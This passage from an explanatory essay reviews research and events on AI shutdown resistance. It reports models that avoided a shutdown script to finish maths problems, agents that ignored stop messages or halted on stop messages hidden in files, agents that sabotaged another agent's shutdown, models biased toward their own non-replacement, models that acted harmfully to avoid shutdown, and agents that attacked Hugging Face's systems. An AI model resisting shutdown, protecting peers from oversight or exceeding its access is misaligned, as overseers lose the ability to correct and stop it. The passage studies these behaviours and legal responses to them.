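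Given this objection, the theorem can't be used to predict how present systems will behave. A weaker concern remains, because applying what a system learned in training to new situations helps only if it learned the right things. If developers reward a system thousands of times for finishing tasks and rarely for abandoning them, it may learn to finish even when someone interrupts it. Thorstad agrees that more practice with shutdown requests during training could improve safety, but says that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show this.

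### The maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested thirteen leading models in an experiment they published in 2026. Each model was given a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

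These models had an unfinished task, a certain shutdown ahead, an easy way to avoid it and no instruction to allow it. The researchers then added instructions:

| Instruction | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Compliance takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, had studied the same kind of test in 2025. When they told three leading models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, the models stopped resisting, even when told they would be wiped and replaced. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been trying to carry out unclear instructions, not to survive. The models also always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished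 the maths.

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues also trace the behaviour to the unfinished task. The two teams disagree more about how reliably instructions remove the behaviour than about its cause.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer much from the maths test. Nobody was in danger if the models continued, the test used a single kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were added came from one model. He reads the results for the other twelve models largely as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems too generous, since the most capable models had the highest rates of resistance before the instructions were added. If that pattern held, later models would need increasingly careful instructions.

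### Stopping during ordinary work

Param Biyani, Thornley and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, they took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real sessions between developers and an AI assistant. With seven models and six versions of the message, this made 63,000 tests.

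An agent may ignore a stop message because it doubts that the sender had the authority to stop it. The researchers therefore gave the models a way to check whether a trusted operator had signed the message. With the check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

They also ran a smaller set of tests without the check. In some of these they hid a stop message in a file or a search result that the agent read during its task, where it had no authority and the right response was to ignore it. On Terminal-Bench the results were:

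| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped on a hidden message, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

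Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests without the check and in none with it, and it was tricked by only one hidden message. Much of the apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone, which is safe in one respect but would let an attacker halt it with a line in a spreadsheet.

Doubt doesn't explain every failure. About 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, or a little under 1% of all the tests there, came after the check had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In other cases the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than a refusal. A separate AI model sorted these explanations into categories, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour.

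The effect of the message's wording is better evidence. Agents had the fewest failures in all three settings when the message said that the team that requested the task had cancelled it, which left them nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, they had the most failures when the message said that 95% of the token budget was gone, and Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to hurry.

The theory also suggests that resistance should rise as a task nears completion, because the agent has less work left before its reward. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% in the earliest part of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked at 4.5% in the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

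*ShutdownMod* mostly tests Thornley's first condition, that an agent shuts down when told to. A model that keeps typing commands has ignored the request, but hasn't tried to stop anyone from making or enforcing it. The low rates therefore don't measure how often these models would interfere with a button if doing so helped their task. We also can't compare them directly with the 88% to 95% in the maths test, where models had to get past the shutdown to count as resisting.

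### Agents that protect other agents

Results from groups of agents are the hardest for both explanations to account for. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) reports that Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart led the work, and etailment's trade-news report *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) describes it as a joint study by Stuttgart and Oxford.

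The researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, with no task that a shutdown would interrupt. The agents therefore can't have sabotaged the shutdown to finish a job, which could be the motive in the maths test. Sabotage was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown seemed more final. It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and much less common when the surroundings made shutdown look routine. Explicitly banning sabotage reduced it but didn't end it.

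Giving the models an unrelated task almost eliminated the sabotage. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect the opposite, because an agent with a task has more use for a partner than an idle agent does. The models may instead have been acting out a situation that the scenario suggested, but these results alone don't show that.

A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found similar behaviour in seven models when completing an assigned task would lead to another model's shutdown. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), some of the models protected even a model they had only had bad dealings with, though much less often. The team defined this behaviour by its results and did not claim that the models had social feelings.

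### A goal or a conflict of instructions?

The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. When a user tells a model to solve ten problems, solving them becomes its goal for that session, and avoiding shutdown helps it do so. This is instrumental reasoning as Omohundro described it, even if the model has no desire to survive and would stop as soon as it understood that stopping took priority. The maths test is some evidence that models can act on such reasoning, but little evidence that they have lasting goals their users didn't give them.

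The fix depends on where the goal comes from. If it comes from the instructions, people can add "and stop when asked" to them. If training has produced a goal that persists regardless of the instructions, a sentence in the prompt may outweigh it only for a while. Even in the first case, the problem that Soares and colleagues raised about penalties in 2015 remains, because nobody can write an instruction against every kind of interference.

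One way to look for a lasting preference is to change only whose survival is at stake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether to replace one AI system with another. A model played the system facing replacement in some tests and the proposed replacement in others, with identical performance figures. A fair adviser would give the same recommendation in both roles. The models' advice shifted most strongly towards the system they were playing when the new system was less than 2% better, where it is easiest to justify keeping the old one. Some of this shift may be advocacy that the assigned roles invited.

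The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found the same difficulty in earlier work. In one experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in a fictional crisis where they faced shutdown, and some acted harmfully to avoid it. But the scenario made a harmful act the only way to protect the model's goal, and some models reasoned about the good of the organisation rather than their own survival. The review concludes that researchers can't yet tell instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenarios provoke.

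It also notes that the studies it covers involved only sudden crises, not agents that hide their abilities or gather resources over a long period. Thornley's third theorem, about patient agents, would apply to those long-term cases. The tests of neutrality by Cullen and colleagues come closer, but they used only small models and written choices.

The theorems also assume that an agent's preferences stay the same whatever other options are on offer, but a single sentence changed the maths results. If each wording is treated as giving the model a new set of preferences, the theorems could apply separately to each set. They would then predict little about the model in general, because someone would first have to find out what it prefers under every wording.

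### The off switch in law

While researchers debate what agents prefer, lawmakers have returned to literal off switches. Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act already requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that such language wrongly treats a legal and institutional problem as a technical one. A switch needs someone with the authority to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and rules for restarting the system.

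Two events from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. The order relied on export-control powers, not on any law about halting AI. In July about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Wiener had warned in 1960 that a switch doesn't help people who don't know it is time to press it.

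Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. Of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system in roughly 80%. Where someone could have stopped it, legal authority was usually missing for economic and informational harms. For physical harms and for agents, the technical ability to stop the system was usually missing.

Stop-button laws therefore address what decision theorists assume, that a button exists and that someone may press it. At most they also cover Thornley's first condition. Requiring a button does not give an agent a reason to leave it alone, and the phrase "safe state" does not specify what a proper shutdown consists of, which the 2015 researchers found hard to define. Of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a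 stop or when the system may run again.

Perez proposes a duty to keep an agent stoppable at every site where someone could halt it, because stopping it in one place may leave the same activity running elsewhere. The 2015 requirement about successors had a similar purpose.
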